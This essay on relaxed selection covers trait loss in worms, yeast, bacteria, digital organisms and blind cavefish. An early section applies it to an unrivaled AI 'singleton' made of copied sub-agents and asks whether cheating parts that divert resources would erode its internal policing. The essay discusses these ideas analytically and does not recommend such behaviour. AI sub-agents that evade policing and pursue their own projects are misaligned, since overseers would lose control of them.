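# Relaxed selection and the decay of costly cooperative traits

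## Relaxed selection and the argument about an AI without rivals

The worm *Limnodrilus hoffmeisteri* had evolved resistance to cadmium, a toxic metal, at a polluted site. After a cleanup removed the cadmium, the resistance declined steeply within 9 to 18 generations, according to *Relaxed selection in the wild*, a review of such losses in natural populations (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009). The cleanup also shrank the worm population, and worms without resistance probably moved in, so the loss may have had more than one cause.

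Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. It also maintains traits that have already evolved. In polluted water, for example, a worm with a damaged resistance gene tends to die before it can pass the damage on. Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of a source of selection that had maintained a trait. Standard examples are eyesight in animals that live in dark caves and defences against a predator that has disappeared.

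Removing one source of selection leaves all the others in place. Lahti and colleagues compare the situation to a sum of vectors, in which each agent of selection pushes the trait in some direction with some strength. What happens to the trait after one vector is removed depends on those that remain. Biologists can often predict which way a trait will move when a strong new pressure appears, but they can't clearly predict this from the disappearance of an old one alone.

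Finite populations also change through genetic drift, which is random change in how common a heritable variant is. Suppose half of a population of 100 asexual organisms carry a variant, and the population stays the same size. Chance alone will typically shift the number of carriers by about five in a single generation, up or down. If the variant gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring, selection adds on average only a quarter of one carrier per generation, much less than the random shift. In a population of one million, the typical random shift is about 500 carriers, while selection adds about 2,500. Drift therefore matters most when populations are small or a variant's advantage is slight.

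A costly cooperative trait benefits a group or partner but puts the individual or part that carries it at a disadvantage. A cheater is a member or part that takes the benefits of cooperation without bearing that disadvantage. Policing is behaviour or machinery that detects, suppresses or removes cheaters, as when honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. It is one kind of cohesion mechanism, which is anything that keeps the parts of a group, an organism or a composite agent working for the whole.

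Selection can act on such traits at two levels, sometimes in opposite directions. Within a group, a cheater keeps the resources that cooperating would use, so it tends to leave more descendants than its neighbours. Biologists call this within-group or lower-level selection. Between groups, cooperators can have the advantage, because a group full of cheaters may fail where a cooperative one survives and multiplies. This between-group or higher-level selection requires several groups, some of which outlast or outreproduce others.

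### An agent with no rivals and many parts

An unrivaled agent is a single top-level decision-maker with no competitor of comparable power. It is usually called a "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

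The definition covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten. It even covers a moral code that everyone follows and that enforces itself. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form some kind of singleton.

If a singleton must by definition have power over internal threats, an agent that has lost control of its parts is no longer a singleton. The claim that a singleton would decay from within is therefore coherent only if it is about an agent that has no outside rivals now but may or may not keep control of its parts. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argued that a stable singleton would need to lack external competitors and also regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise.

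A single AI could still have domestic affairs, because a singleton "need not be monolithic", as Bostrom puts it, and could contain an enormous variety of agents with goals of their own. An agent in charge of a planet has many things to do at once, and copying itself is an easy way to do them. Bostrom notes that artificial intelligences could reproduce almost instantly, and a copy would need no time to mature. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so any part of the agent there must make many decisions without consulting the rest. An AI might also create specialised sub-agents, and Bostrom raises the possibility that it could deliberately run evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity.

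Copies that start out identical can behave differently once they receive different tasks, information and resources. The system as a whole would then need a way to control them. It might inspect their work, restrict their right to copy themselves, or shut down those that divert resources to their own projects. Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for different types of agent, perhaps with a ban on creating the most dangerous types. Inspection would use computing power that could go to other work, and rules strict enough to stop cheaters will sometimes stop useful experiments.

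### The argument in steps

The argument that such an agent would lose its cohesion runs as follows.

1. A costly trait lasts only while selection maintains it.
2. Cohesion mechanisms are costly, and competition with rivals is the selection that maintains them.
3. An unrivaled agent has no rivals.
4. Therefore the cohesion mechanisms of an unrivaled agent will erode.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true as written. It depends largely on the word "only" in the opening premise and on the claim that competition with rivals is the only source of selection. If either is weakened to "often" or "partly", the argument supports only a statement about risk.

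States offer the clearest case for giving rivals so large a role. Bostrom observes that if one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake or invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and more successful neighbours may inspire reform. None of these corrections would operate in a bad singleton. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately maintain diverse societies within itself to reduce the hazard.

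The economist Robin Hanson makes a closely related argument about human culture in *Our Big Oops* (2025). Hanson argues that three hundred years ago the world held hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease tested them severely, and neighbours soon replaced any that went astray. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite monoculture, while wealth, health and peace have removed most of the testing, so cultures now hardly ever die. Hanson expects norms that individuals cannot easily vary on their own to drift until they no longer sustain the societies that hold them, and offers falling fertility as the most plausible case. *Will World Government Rot?* extends the worry to global institutions, suggesting that weaker outside competition leaves political processes freer to turn to internal conflict.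 A similar argument about large companies is that a manager's career can come to depend more on contests with colleagues than on how the company fares.

Applied to AI, these are arguments by analogy, and the human cases differ from the AI case in at least one important way. A singleton has a central decision-maker by definition, but Hanson's monoculture does not, so nobody in it is in a position to notice the decline and order a repair.

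The absence of rivals is also different from the absence of competitive pressure. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* by Assadi names three conditions that could in principle stop competition from steering history: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If defenders had a strong enough advantage, a state could have many rivals but face little pressure from them. If relaxed selection erodes cohesion, it could do so in such a state too, although the rivals would still be there to exploit a collapse.

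### Two senses of "drift"

People who find the argument persuasive often say that the agent would "drift", a word with two nearly opposite meanings. In population genetics, drift is the random part of change, such as the 500 carriers gained or lost by luck in the example of a million organisms. In the mathematics of random processes, it means the steady part, which in the same example is the 2,500 carriers that selection adds every generation. Everyday speech uses the word both for aimless wandering and for steady movement in one direction, like that of a log floating downstream.

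Hanson uses the word in both senses and distinguishes them in *Our Big Oops*. Cultures can decay through "unpredictable random walks" away from behaviour that once worked, or through "predictable drifts" back to the lazier, more selfish human nature that earlier cultural selection had moved people away from.

Random change has no preferred direction, but it makes a well-adapted system worse on average. Hanson argues in *Culture-Oriented History* that the space of possible cultures has many dimensions and that highly adaptive locations fill only a tiny fraction of it. A culture that starts in a good place and then moves at random will almost certainly leave it. The same holds for machinery. Suppose a policing system has many settings, each with ten possible values, only one of which works. A random reset breaks a working setting nine times in ten but repairs a broken one only one time in ten.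 A system that begins with every setting right will therefore decline until about a tenth of its settings work.

Directional decay needs a force to drive it, and for a composite agent the obvious candidate is lower-level selection, in which parts that don't cooperate gain resources or make more copies of themselves, and so make up a growing share of the whole. This differs somewhat from Hanson's predictable drift, which relies on an inherited human nature that persists beneath the culture, but both have a reliable direction. Decay by lower-level selection can also reinforce itself, because a part that weakens the policing system makes further cheating easier.

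The argument needs different support depending on whether its defender means random change or lower-level selection. For random change, the defender must show that errors arise in the cohesion mechanisms, go unrepaired, and do enough damage to matter. The errors need not benefit any part. An argument from lower-level selection requires evidence that the agent's parts vary in how far they cooperate, that parts benefit from cheating, and that those which cheat pass the habit on to copies or successors. Accurate copying does not fully prevent cheating from spreading, because parts can also learn new habits, which can then spread.

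The two processes also need different remedies. Comparing a copy with its original can catch accidental damage, but not a faithful copy that benefits from cheating. Evidence for one process is therefore poor evidence for the other, and showing that random errors accumulate does not show that selfish parts will take over.

### Where the argument can fail

Lahti and colleagues describe eight paths that a trait can follow after a source of selection weakens, and complete evolutionary loss is only one of them. Biologists used to assume that unused traits decay gradually as neutral mutations accumulate. A trait may instead persist because it serves some other purpose, or it may acquire a new one. Flightless steamer-ducks, for example, now use their wings to row across the water. It is therefore also an open question whether an agent without rivals would automatically lose its cohesion mechanisms.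 The agent would still have goals, and parts that work against one another could get in the way. That might be reason enough to keep devoting resources to policing them, or it might no longer be enough once failure doesn't bring defeat.

Darwin's contemporary George Romanes distinguished two causes of a trait's decay, the mere cessation of selection and direct selection against the trait. The second requires competitors. Cavefish that put less energy into eyes can outbreed other cavefish, but an agent without rivals has nobody to outbreed by putting less into policing. Bostrom points out that a singleton would face "no higher level at which evolutionary selection could gain foothold" and penalise it for failing to maximise economic output. Losing its rivals therefore also frees it from outside pressure to economise. Only accident, competition among its own parts, or a decision at the top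 to stop maintaining it could then erode its cohesion.

The general theory does not rule out a counterpart to these biological processes inside an AI. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Cultural Evolution* calls explanations by natural selection "substrate-neutral" because they apply wherever entities in one generation give rise to similar entities in the next, whatever those entities are made of. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich are more doubtful about AI. They argue that even a ruthless market may not favour selfish traits as long as intelligent planners choose which systems to keep, because the planners may prefer docility and obedience. But they accept AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's warning that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger to human societies if they reproduced on their own, without human supervision and in truly Darwinian competition.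 Boudry and Friederich are discussing selection among separate AI systems. Within a single agent, the corresponding question is whether the top level decides which parts get copied or the parts can determine that among themselves.

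## How an unused trait is lost: random damage and saved costs

Geneticists still distinguish, as George Romanes did, between the end of selection for a trait and selection against it. If a trait is merely useless, selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it, so they build up, which biologists call mutation accumulation. If the trait also reduces the number of offspring its carriers leave, selection favors individuals without it and spreads the loss. Either process can leave a whole population without the trait, but selection can do it hundreds of times faster.

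### Random damage

Most mutations that affect a working trait make it worse. Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein (2012), in *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress*, point out that demolishing an organised structure is much simpler than building one. For example, the four limbs of land vertebrates probably evolved only once, but lizards and snakes alone may have lost limbs as many as 25 times.

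Once a trait stops mattering, a damaged version of it becomes neutral, meaning it doesn't affect how many offspring its carrier leaves. Chance alone then determines whether the damaged version disappears or spreads.

The mathematics is simplest for a haploid population, in which each individual carries one copy of every gene, as bacteria do. Suppose the population is asexual and stays at N individuals. Far enough in the future, every member will descend from one of the N individuals alive today. If no variant affects reproduction, all N have the same chance of being that ancestor. A new neutral mutation starts in one individual, so it has a 1/N chance of becoming fixed, meaning that every member of the population carries it.

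Let u be the probability that a newborn individual carries a new mutation that breaks the trait. Each generation produces N × u such mutations, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. Broken variants that will eventually take over therefore arise at a rate of

N × u × 1/N = u

per generation. The population size cancels out, because a larger population produces more mutations but gives each of them a smaller chance.

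In a population of 100,000 with a mutation rate of one in a million, a new broken variant appears about once every ten generations, but only one in 100,000 will spread to the whole population. The average wait for a successful one is therefore a million generations. Because it spreads only by chance, it then needs roughly another 200,000 generations, twice the population size, to reach everyone.

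In much larger populations, many different broken variants accumulate before any single one spreads to the whole population. The share of individuals with a working trait still shrinks at the same average rate, and would be about 37 per cent after a million generations.

Few biologists have measured this kind of decay in the wild. Lahti and colleagues describe one attempt in trembling aspen, a tree that can spread as a clone for long periods without reproducing sexually. Comparisons of viable pollen in clones of different ages suggested that sexual fitness falls by 0.01 to 0.1 per cent a year.

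### When selection is too weak to act

The selection coefficient, s, is a variant's proportional reproductive advantage or disadvantage. A variant with an s of 0.01 leaves 1 per cent more offspring per generation than its competitors. Selection reliably overcomes genetic drift only if s is large compared with 1/N, where N is the population size. A variant whose s is well below 1/N behaves almost like a neutral one.

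The change from one regime to the other is gradual. Compared with a neutral variant, one with a small advantage s is more likely to become fixed by a factor of about

2Ns / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

In a population of 100,000, 1/N is 0.001 per cent. With the same mutation rate of one in a million, the formula gives these average waits for a broken variant that will spread:

| Advantage of losing the trait | Average wait in generations |
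|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 per cent | 906,000 |
| 0.001 per cent (equal to 1/N) | 432,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 50,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 5,000 |
| 1 per cent | 500 |

The formula also covers harmful variants, for which s is negative. Suppose the trait has lost its main use but still helps a little, so that breaking it lowers fitness by 0.01 per cent. In the population of 100,000, the average wait rises from a million generations to about 24 trillion. In a population of 1,000, it rises only to about 1.1 million, because 0.01 per cent is well below 1/N (0.1 per cent).

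If a costly trait lasts only while selection maintains it, its survival depends on population size as well as on its benefit. A remaining net benefit too small to notice can preserve the trait almost indefinitely in a large population, but in a small one the trait can decay even though its benefit has not changed. In the extreme case, a population of one, selection among members is impossible and any unrepaired change is fixed at once.

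Real populations fluctuate in size, and some members reproduce far more than others. Geneticists therefore replace N in the threshold with the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. The effective size is often much smaller than the actual number of individuals.

### Saved costs

Now suppose the trait reduces its carriers' offspring by 1 per cent. A mutant without it has a selective advantage (s) of 0.01, and its chance of fixation is about 2s, or 2 per cent. Even favourable mutations usually die out, because their first few carriers may fail to reproduce by chance. In the population of 100,000, a broken variant still appears every ten generations, but one in fifty now becomes fixed, so the average wait is 500 generations.

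Once the variant is established, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about 1 per cent per generation. It has to rise from 1 to 100,000 to 100,000 to 1, a ten-billion-fold increase, which takes about 2,300 generations. The whole loss takes about 2,800 generations, compared with 1.2 million for a trait that costs nothing.

Population size no longer cancels out, because a population ten times as large produces ten times as many mutants, each with the same 2 per cent chance. The wait therefore falls to 50 generations.

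Lahti and colleagues distinguish constitutive costs, which come with the trait in every environment, from contingent costs, which depend on local conditions. Some mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered nerve enzyme, but this enzyme does its normal job less well. That cost is constitutive, so it remains after spraying stops. A burrowing rodent's eyes may carry a contingent cost, since living underground probably makes eye injuries more likely.

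The cost of a trait can also fall over time. In a New England population of potato beetles, one of several costs of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genetic changes compensated for it. An old trait may therefore have little remaining cost by the time it becomes useless.

In *The cost of gene expression underlies a fitness trade-off in yeast*, Lang, Murray and Botstein (2009) measured a saved cost directly. They isolated 45 yeast mutants that had stopped responding to a chemical mating signal and measured how fast they grew in competition with normal cells. Excluding a few clones with severe growth defects, the mutants had an average advantage of about 1.5 per cent per generation, compared with 0.08 per cent for clones that had not been selected for this loss of response.

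When Lang and colleagues deleted the gene for the receptor that detects the signal, the cells became sterile but grew no faster. Deleting any of three genes that keep the mating machinery switched on at a low level made cells grow 0.8 to 1.7 per cent faster. The fastest-growing mutants had all reduced the activity of the same 23 genes, so the advantage came from no longer making products the cells didn't need, not from sterility itself. A mutation that disables a trait without reducing the resources it uses has no such advantage.

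Lang and colleagues also studied a gene variant, common in laboratory yeast, that raises mating success by about 30 per cent per round but slows growth by about 1 per cent per generation. These figures imply that the mating benefit offsets the slower growth if cells compete for mates about once every 30 generations. Even a trait with a fairly large growth disadvantage can therefore persist with only occasional use.

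### Spores that bacteria no longer need

*Bacillus subtilis* is a bacterium that survives starvation by forming a spore, a dormant and very resistant cell. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, estimate that making and reviving one spore takes nearly 10 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or roughly 10 per cent of the cell's total energy budget. A population with constant food uses almost none of this energy, because the genes for sporulation are mostly inactive during growth. The little it does use goes into copying the genes' DNA at each division.

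Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007) analysed five populations that had evolved for 6,000 generations in conditions where spores were of no use. They used simulations and statistical regression to test whether mutation alone could account for the decline in sporulation. It could in four populations, but in the fifth they found evidence that selection had contributed. Selection may also have played a small part in the other four, where a weak effect would have been hard to detect.

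Sporulation is a very large target for mutations, which helps explain why it is lost so much faster than in the million-generation example. Karakoç and colleagues use estimates that about 5 per cent of a genome of 4.2 million DNA letters is devoted to sporulation, and that each letter has about a 3.35 in ten billion chance of being miscopied per generation. That makes about seven changes in these genes per 100,000 cell divisions. Even if every change destroyed sporulation, the average wait would be about 14,000 generations.

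A higher mutation rate could speed up the loss of an unused trait. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication of a Bacillus subtilis* describes a strain that lost the ability to form spores after long growth in rich medium and also accumulated mutations in its DNA repair genes. Damage to repair genes commonly raises the mutation rate. Another strain, which evolved in rich medium for a shorter time, could still form spores.

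Sporulation declines much faster if cells keep using it at the wrong time. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025, *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*) grew replicate populations through 11 cycles in which food ran out and then returned. Spore production had fallen by the fourth cycle and kept falling, and the replicates developed similar genetic changes. Forming a spore takes 8 to 10 hours, whereas an ordinary division takes an hour or less, so a cell that commits to dormancy just before food returns falls behind those that don't. Eleven cycles allow far too few generations for random damage at ordinary mutation rates to cause this decline, and the similar changes across replicates also indicate selection.

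Even silent genes may burden a cell enough for selection to remove them. Karakoç and colleagues compared the rate at which beneficial deletions become fixed with the rate for neutral substitutions, which are changes to single DNA letters. The ratio of the two rates is the formula given earlier, with effective population size in place of N, multiplied by the relative mutation rates. Because substitutions arise nearly three times as often as deletions in *Bacillus*, a deletion needs an advantage of about 1.3 divided by the effective population size to become fixed at the same rate. Under published population estimates, deletions of about a thousand letters, the length of a typical gene, exceed that threshold.

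The comparison probably understates how much deletions contribute to trait loss, because many substitutions leave a gene working, whereas deleting the whole gene removes its function. The comparison is still a calculation of what selection could do, and Karakoç and colleagues consider it unresolved how much neutral and selected loss each matter in nature.

Populations of one species can also lose the same trait for different reasons. *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis* (2006) reports that populations evolved in two different environments all lost the ability to grow on a minimal medium. The pattern of loss suggested that selection was the cause in one environment, but the cause in the other remained unclear.

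### Lenski's *E. coli* lines

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and began feeding them glucose. Each day researchers move a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium, where the cells go through about 6.6 generations. Since 1988, selection for the ability to use most other foods has been weak or absent.

Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, tested whether random damage caused the loss of unused functions. Three populations had become mutators early on, with mutation rates that had risen about 100-fold. If random damage were the cause, they should have lost far more functions than the other populations, but after 20,000 generations they had not lost significantly more. Most losses had also occurred early, when beneficial mutations were spreading fastest.

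Cooper concluded that the more important cause was antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that improves one trait damages another. Here, mutations that improved growth on glucose would have damaged the use of other foods. In such cases selection causes the loss, although the benefit need not come from saving the cost of the lost function. Cooper and Lenski published the comparison as a paper in the same year.

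Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, reversed the conclusion of earlier work, which had relied on plates that detect respiration with a dye. By that measure, the populations had become worse even at using glucose, although their competitive fitness on it had risen by about 70 per cent. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, using samples from generations 20,000 and 50,000.

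At 20,000 generations, growth had improved in 165 combinations of strain and food and declined in 99. By 50,000 generations, it had improved in 119 and declined in 167. Most of the declines were in the mutator strains, which by then numbered seven and had 115 of the declines and 39 of the improvements. The other strains had 52 declines and 80 improvements.

This is roughly what the neutral rule predicts. If the mutation rate for breaking an unused function is one in a million per generation, a population will fix an average of 0.05 breaks per function in 50,000 generations. If the rate is 100 times higher throughout, the average is five. Cooper's test at 20,000 generations was too early to show much of this difference, and it also had the problem with the dye.

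The counts do not show how common losses are across all foods, because Leiby and Marx mostly chose foods for which earlier studies had reported a decline. They also found clear exceptions to loss through random damage. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations, which Cooper attributed to a combination of causes. A mobile piece of DNA beside the ribose genes made deletions extremely frequent, the deletions gave a small growth advantage, and some occurred in cells that carried other mutations that were more beneficial.

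### Digital organisms in Avida

Leiby and Marx note that the only sure way to identify the cause of a loss is to isolate individual mutations and measure their effects. This is slow in bacteria but much easier in Avida, software in which self-copying programs mutate and compete. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2007) took programs that could perform several computations and let them evolve in an environment that rewarded only one. They then isolated the mutations that had eliminated unused functions.

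An experimenter can insert such a mutation into the program in which it first arose and count the offspring. Selection can explain the mutation's spread if it raises reproduction, but if it has no effect, it must have spread by chance or by hitchhiking (being carried along in a program that also had a beneficial mutation). Experimenters can therefore use Avida to separate the causes mutation by mutation. They cannot use it to measure how fast traits decay in nature, because they choose the mutation rate and population size themselves.

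### Genetic traces of the two processes

Random damage tends to break different genes at different times in separate populations, and to break more of them where mutation rates are higher. Many genes remain recognisable for a long time, with only small errors. The *E. coli* mutators seem to have been at this stage. In 35 of 61 cases where a mutator had lost the ability to grow on a food at 37°C, Leiby and Marx restored growth by lowering the temperature to 30°C. This worked in only 6 of 23 cases among the other strains. Cooling probably worked because mutations had made the enzymes unstable without destroying them.

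Losses driven by selection are usually more uniform. Replicate populations lose the trait early, often through changes in the same genes. In a sexual species, a favoured variant spreads before the DNA around it is reshuffled much, so that stretch of the genome becomes unusually similar across the population. Researchers have used genetic evidence of selection to study eye loss in cavefish.

These patterns can be misleading. Every population lost the use of its ribose genes partly because those genes were so prone to deletion, and a high deletion rate would produce some parallel losses even without selection. Selection can also cause losses that differ between populations, because populations can adapt to the same environment through different mutations.

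The two processes can also happen in sequence. Once a favoured mutation has switched off a trait, the trait's other genes may become neutral and start to collect random damage. A biologist who sequences the genes much later will find many faults and may not be able to tell which came first.

Lahti and colleagues report that most studies that looked for selection in the loss of a trait found it. This is good evidence that saved costs and trade-offs are common, but it doesn't establish how often they are the main cause. Biologists may look for selection mainly where they already suspect a cost, and neutral loss in a large population is usually too slow to observe.

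Genetic evidence can also show that a trait is still in use. The parasitic plant *Cuscuta*, or dodder, takes its food from other plants, but its photosynthesis genes appear to be under strong selection against harmful changes. This suggests that the genes still do something useful.

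## Why cavefish lost their eyes and their schooling

The Mexican tetra (*Astyanax mexicanus*) is a small freshwater fish with two forms. The surface form lives in rivers, has working eyes and swims in schools. The cave form lives in at least 30 Mexican caves, where there is no light and usually little food. It is pale and blind, sleeps less and doesn't school. The two forms can still interbreed, so geneticists can cross them and identify which genetic variants go with which traits. Biologists often present cave animals as a textbook example of relaxed selection, according to the Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution.

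Cavefish embryos still start to build eyes. The eyes break down by about the fifth day of development, and skin and connective tissue grow over the remains (BrainFacts, *How the Blind Cavefish Lost Its Sight*, 2021). Cavefish have therefore kept at least part of the genetic programme for making an eye.

Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, compared the genomes of 248 fish from 18 caves and eight surface sites. They concluded that surface fish had colonised caves at least twice, from two separate lineages. Both cave lineages split from their surface relatives about 161,000 to 190,000 years ago, assuming one generation per year. Earlier work had put the age of the cave populations at two to three million years. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* cites several studies that support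 an even later date, in the Late Pleistocene, which began about 129,000 years ago.

Biologists have proposed three main explanations for why cavefish lost their eyes. Random mutations that damaged the eyes may have accumulated once sight was useless, which is the modern version of Darwin's view that the eyes disappeared through disuse. Selection may have favoured blind fish because eyes use energy. Or selection may have favoured some other trait, such as a better sense of taste, and shrunk the eyes as a side effect. More than one of these explanations can be true.

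The younger dates make random damage less plausible as the whole explanation. Roback, Ferrufino and colleagues (2025) use an effective population size of 32,000 for Pachón cave in *Population Genomics of Premature Termination Codons in Cavefish With Substantial Trait Loss*. Because fish carry two copies of each gene, a neutral variant that eventually spreads to every fish in such a population takes about 128,000 generations to do so. If a useless gene has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking per generation, new mutations would have broken only about one in 20 such genes in every fish after 175,000 generations. An eye depends on many genes, so some damage is likely, and broken variants already present in the founders would have sped up the process. But such thorough loss in one cave after another is harder to explain by random damage alone.

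### Crosses between cave and surface fish

In 2007 Protas and colleagues crossed cave fish with surface fish and then bred the hybrids with one another. In more than 500 of the grandchildren, they looked for quantitative trait loci (QTLs), stretches of the genome where different variants are associated with differences in a trait. At every eye QTL, the cave variant was associated with smaller eyes. At the pigment QTLs, some cave variants were associated with fewer pigment cells and others with more, as *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* recounts.

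The cave variants at the eye QTLs consistently shrink the eye, which Protas and colleagues took as evidence of selection, according to *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint*, a study of cave crustaceans. If chance had spread these variants, some might have been expected to enlarge the eye. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) put the number of eye QTLs at 12 in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*. If each variant were equally likely to enlarge or shrink the eye, all 12 would shrink it only once in 4,096 cases.

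However, random mutations in a working eye are much more likely to shrink it than to enlarge it. If nine in ten mutations shrink it, all 12 variants would do so in 28 per cent of cases even without selection. The argument for selection therefore rests mainly on the contrast with pigment, where chance seems to have produced a mixture of increases and decreases.

Pigment is an unreliable standard of comparison, though. Hybrids with vision loss can be unusually dark, so some cave variants may add pigment cells by impairing sight. Selection also seems to have acted on pigment. The two cave lineages have lost different parts of *oca2*, a gene that affects pigment and sleep, and Moran and colleagues found signs that selection had favoured different variants of it in each lineage.

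### The energy cost of seeing

In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) estimated how much energy the sighted form uses for its eyes and optic tectum, a part of the brain that processes visual signals. These tissues accounted for 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish and 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish. The share falls because the eyes and brain make up less of a larger body.

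A fish that saves 15 per cent of its resting energy need not leave 15 per cent more offspring, so these percentages are not selection coefficients. But selection can act on a much smaller advantage. In a population of 32,000, it begins to outweigh drift at an advantage of roughly 0.003 per cent. If the 15 per cent saving led to only 0.015 per cent more offspring, the advantage would still be five times that threshold.

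The energy saved by losing eyes matters less if food is plentiful. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a cave population of *Eigenmannia*, a fish that senses its surroundings with an electric field. Generating the field can take up to a quarter of the energy a fish uses, yet the cave fish produced stronger fields on average than their surface neighbours. The researchers infer that the cave fish have enough food and that saving energy was probably not the main reason they lost their eyes. This is only moderate evidence against the energy explanation, even for *Eigenmannia*, because the electric field is useful in the dark and a fish with enough energy to produce it may still benefit from losing eyes it cannot use.

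Direct measurements of selection are rare, but one comes from *Gammarus minus*, a small crustacean with both cave and spring populations. In 1992 Jones and colleagues compared adults that had found a mate with adults that had not. Selection favoured smaller eyes in the caves and larger eyes in the springs, but it remains unclear why small eyes are an advantage.

### Eye loss as a side effect

Hedgehog is a signalling protein that helps organise the embryo. According to earlier work summarised by Cartwright and colleagues, more hedgehog signalling changes a cavefish's feeding structures in ways that help it find food, but also makes eye tissue degenerate. Cavefish also have more taste buds and larger olfactory bulbs, which process smell. *Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity* suggests that such gains may have come at the expense of traits suited to life on the surface. If one change in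 development both improves feeding and destroys the eyes, selection for better feeding could spread blindness even if eyes had no disadvantage.

Selection for swimming towards vibrations, which probably helps cavefish find food in the dark, may also have contributed to eye loss. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* reported two regions of the genome with QTLs for both this behaviour and eye size, and argued that selection for the behaviour had helped to remove the eyes. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish may facilitate the evolution*, replied that the data did not establish that the same genes affected both traits. Many other QTLs lie in the same regions, so different genes might be responsible. Borowsky thought that drift, direct selection against eyes and side effects probably all contribute.

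Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, tested whether larvae with smaller eyes feed better in the first month of life. Young cavefish catch more prey in the dark than young surface fish, but hybrid larvae with reduced eyes had no advantage. This suggests that the variants that shrink the eyes do not also improve early feeding, though they could still provide a benefit later in life.

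### Sighted fish from the surface

Surface fish still enter the caves and bring gene variants for working eyes. Cartwright and colleagues cite estimates that these immigrants make up 0.01% to 1% of a cave population each generation. They modelled whether blindness could evolve despite this immigration.

Suppose first that blindness has no advantage. Let m be the immigrants' share of the cave population, u the rate at which mutation turns a sighted variant into a blind one, and Q the frequency of the blind variant on the surface. When m and u are small, the blind variant settles in the cave at a frequency of about

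(mQ + u) / (m + u).

Cartwright and colleagues set u at one in a million and Q at 1 per cent. With these values and the lowest immigration estimate, the blind variant would settle at only about 2 per cent. Without selection, blindness can become common only if immigration is rarer than mutation, which means the cave must be almost completely isolated.

They then calculated that, with 12 genes of equal effect, the total advantage of blindness must be about 48 times the immigration rate for the blind variants to become the majority. This means a selection coefficient between 0.005 and 0.5, depending on the immigration rate. Raising the variants' frequency to 90 per cent would require roughly five times that advantage. At the highest immigration rate, blind fish would need more than three times as many offspring as sighted ones to reach that frequency, which is hard to believe.

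The model treats every immigrant as a potential parent, so the required advantage would be smaller if few immigrants breed. Laboratory experiments had found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish in light or darkness, although advantages near the top of the range should have been noticeable.

Cartwright and colleagues therefore revived the zoologist E. Ray Lankester's idea, proposed about ninety years earlier, that sighted fish may swim towards the light and leave the cave. Even if they were only 2 per cent more likely to leave than blind fish, blindness would spread considerably more easily. Their departure would act as selection inside the cave by removing variants for sight from the breeding population, even if eyes did not reduce survival or reproduction. It could also explain why the eye variants all have effects in the same direction.

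### Broken genes

Genome studies show the effects of drift in the caves more clearly. Roback and colleagues examined 138 fish for premature stop codons, which are single-letter mutations that cut a protein short. They found 4,366 in 3,398 genes. Fewer than 2 per cent had reached a frequency of 80 per cent or more in surface populations, compared with 7 to 30 per cent in cave populations.

Roback and colleagues then simulated one chromosome in populations of different sizes, with the same mix of mildly and strongly harmful mutations. Almost none of the new stop codons became common in a population of 250,000, but 11 per cent did in one of 32,000 and 88 per cent in one of 1,000. Small population size is therefore enough to explain the excess in the caves, even if breaking the genes brought no benefit. But selection still acted on the cavefish. A simulation in which stop codons did no harm left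 155 on the chromosome, whereas the Pachón fish had only 20.

This is good evidence for drift in cavefish genomes but weaker evidence that drift removed the eyes. The damaged genes were less common in QTL regions for eye traits than genes without premature stop codons. The damaged genes also tended to be active in fewer tissues and to have more close relatives that might do the same job, so many of the mutations may have little effect.

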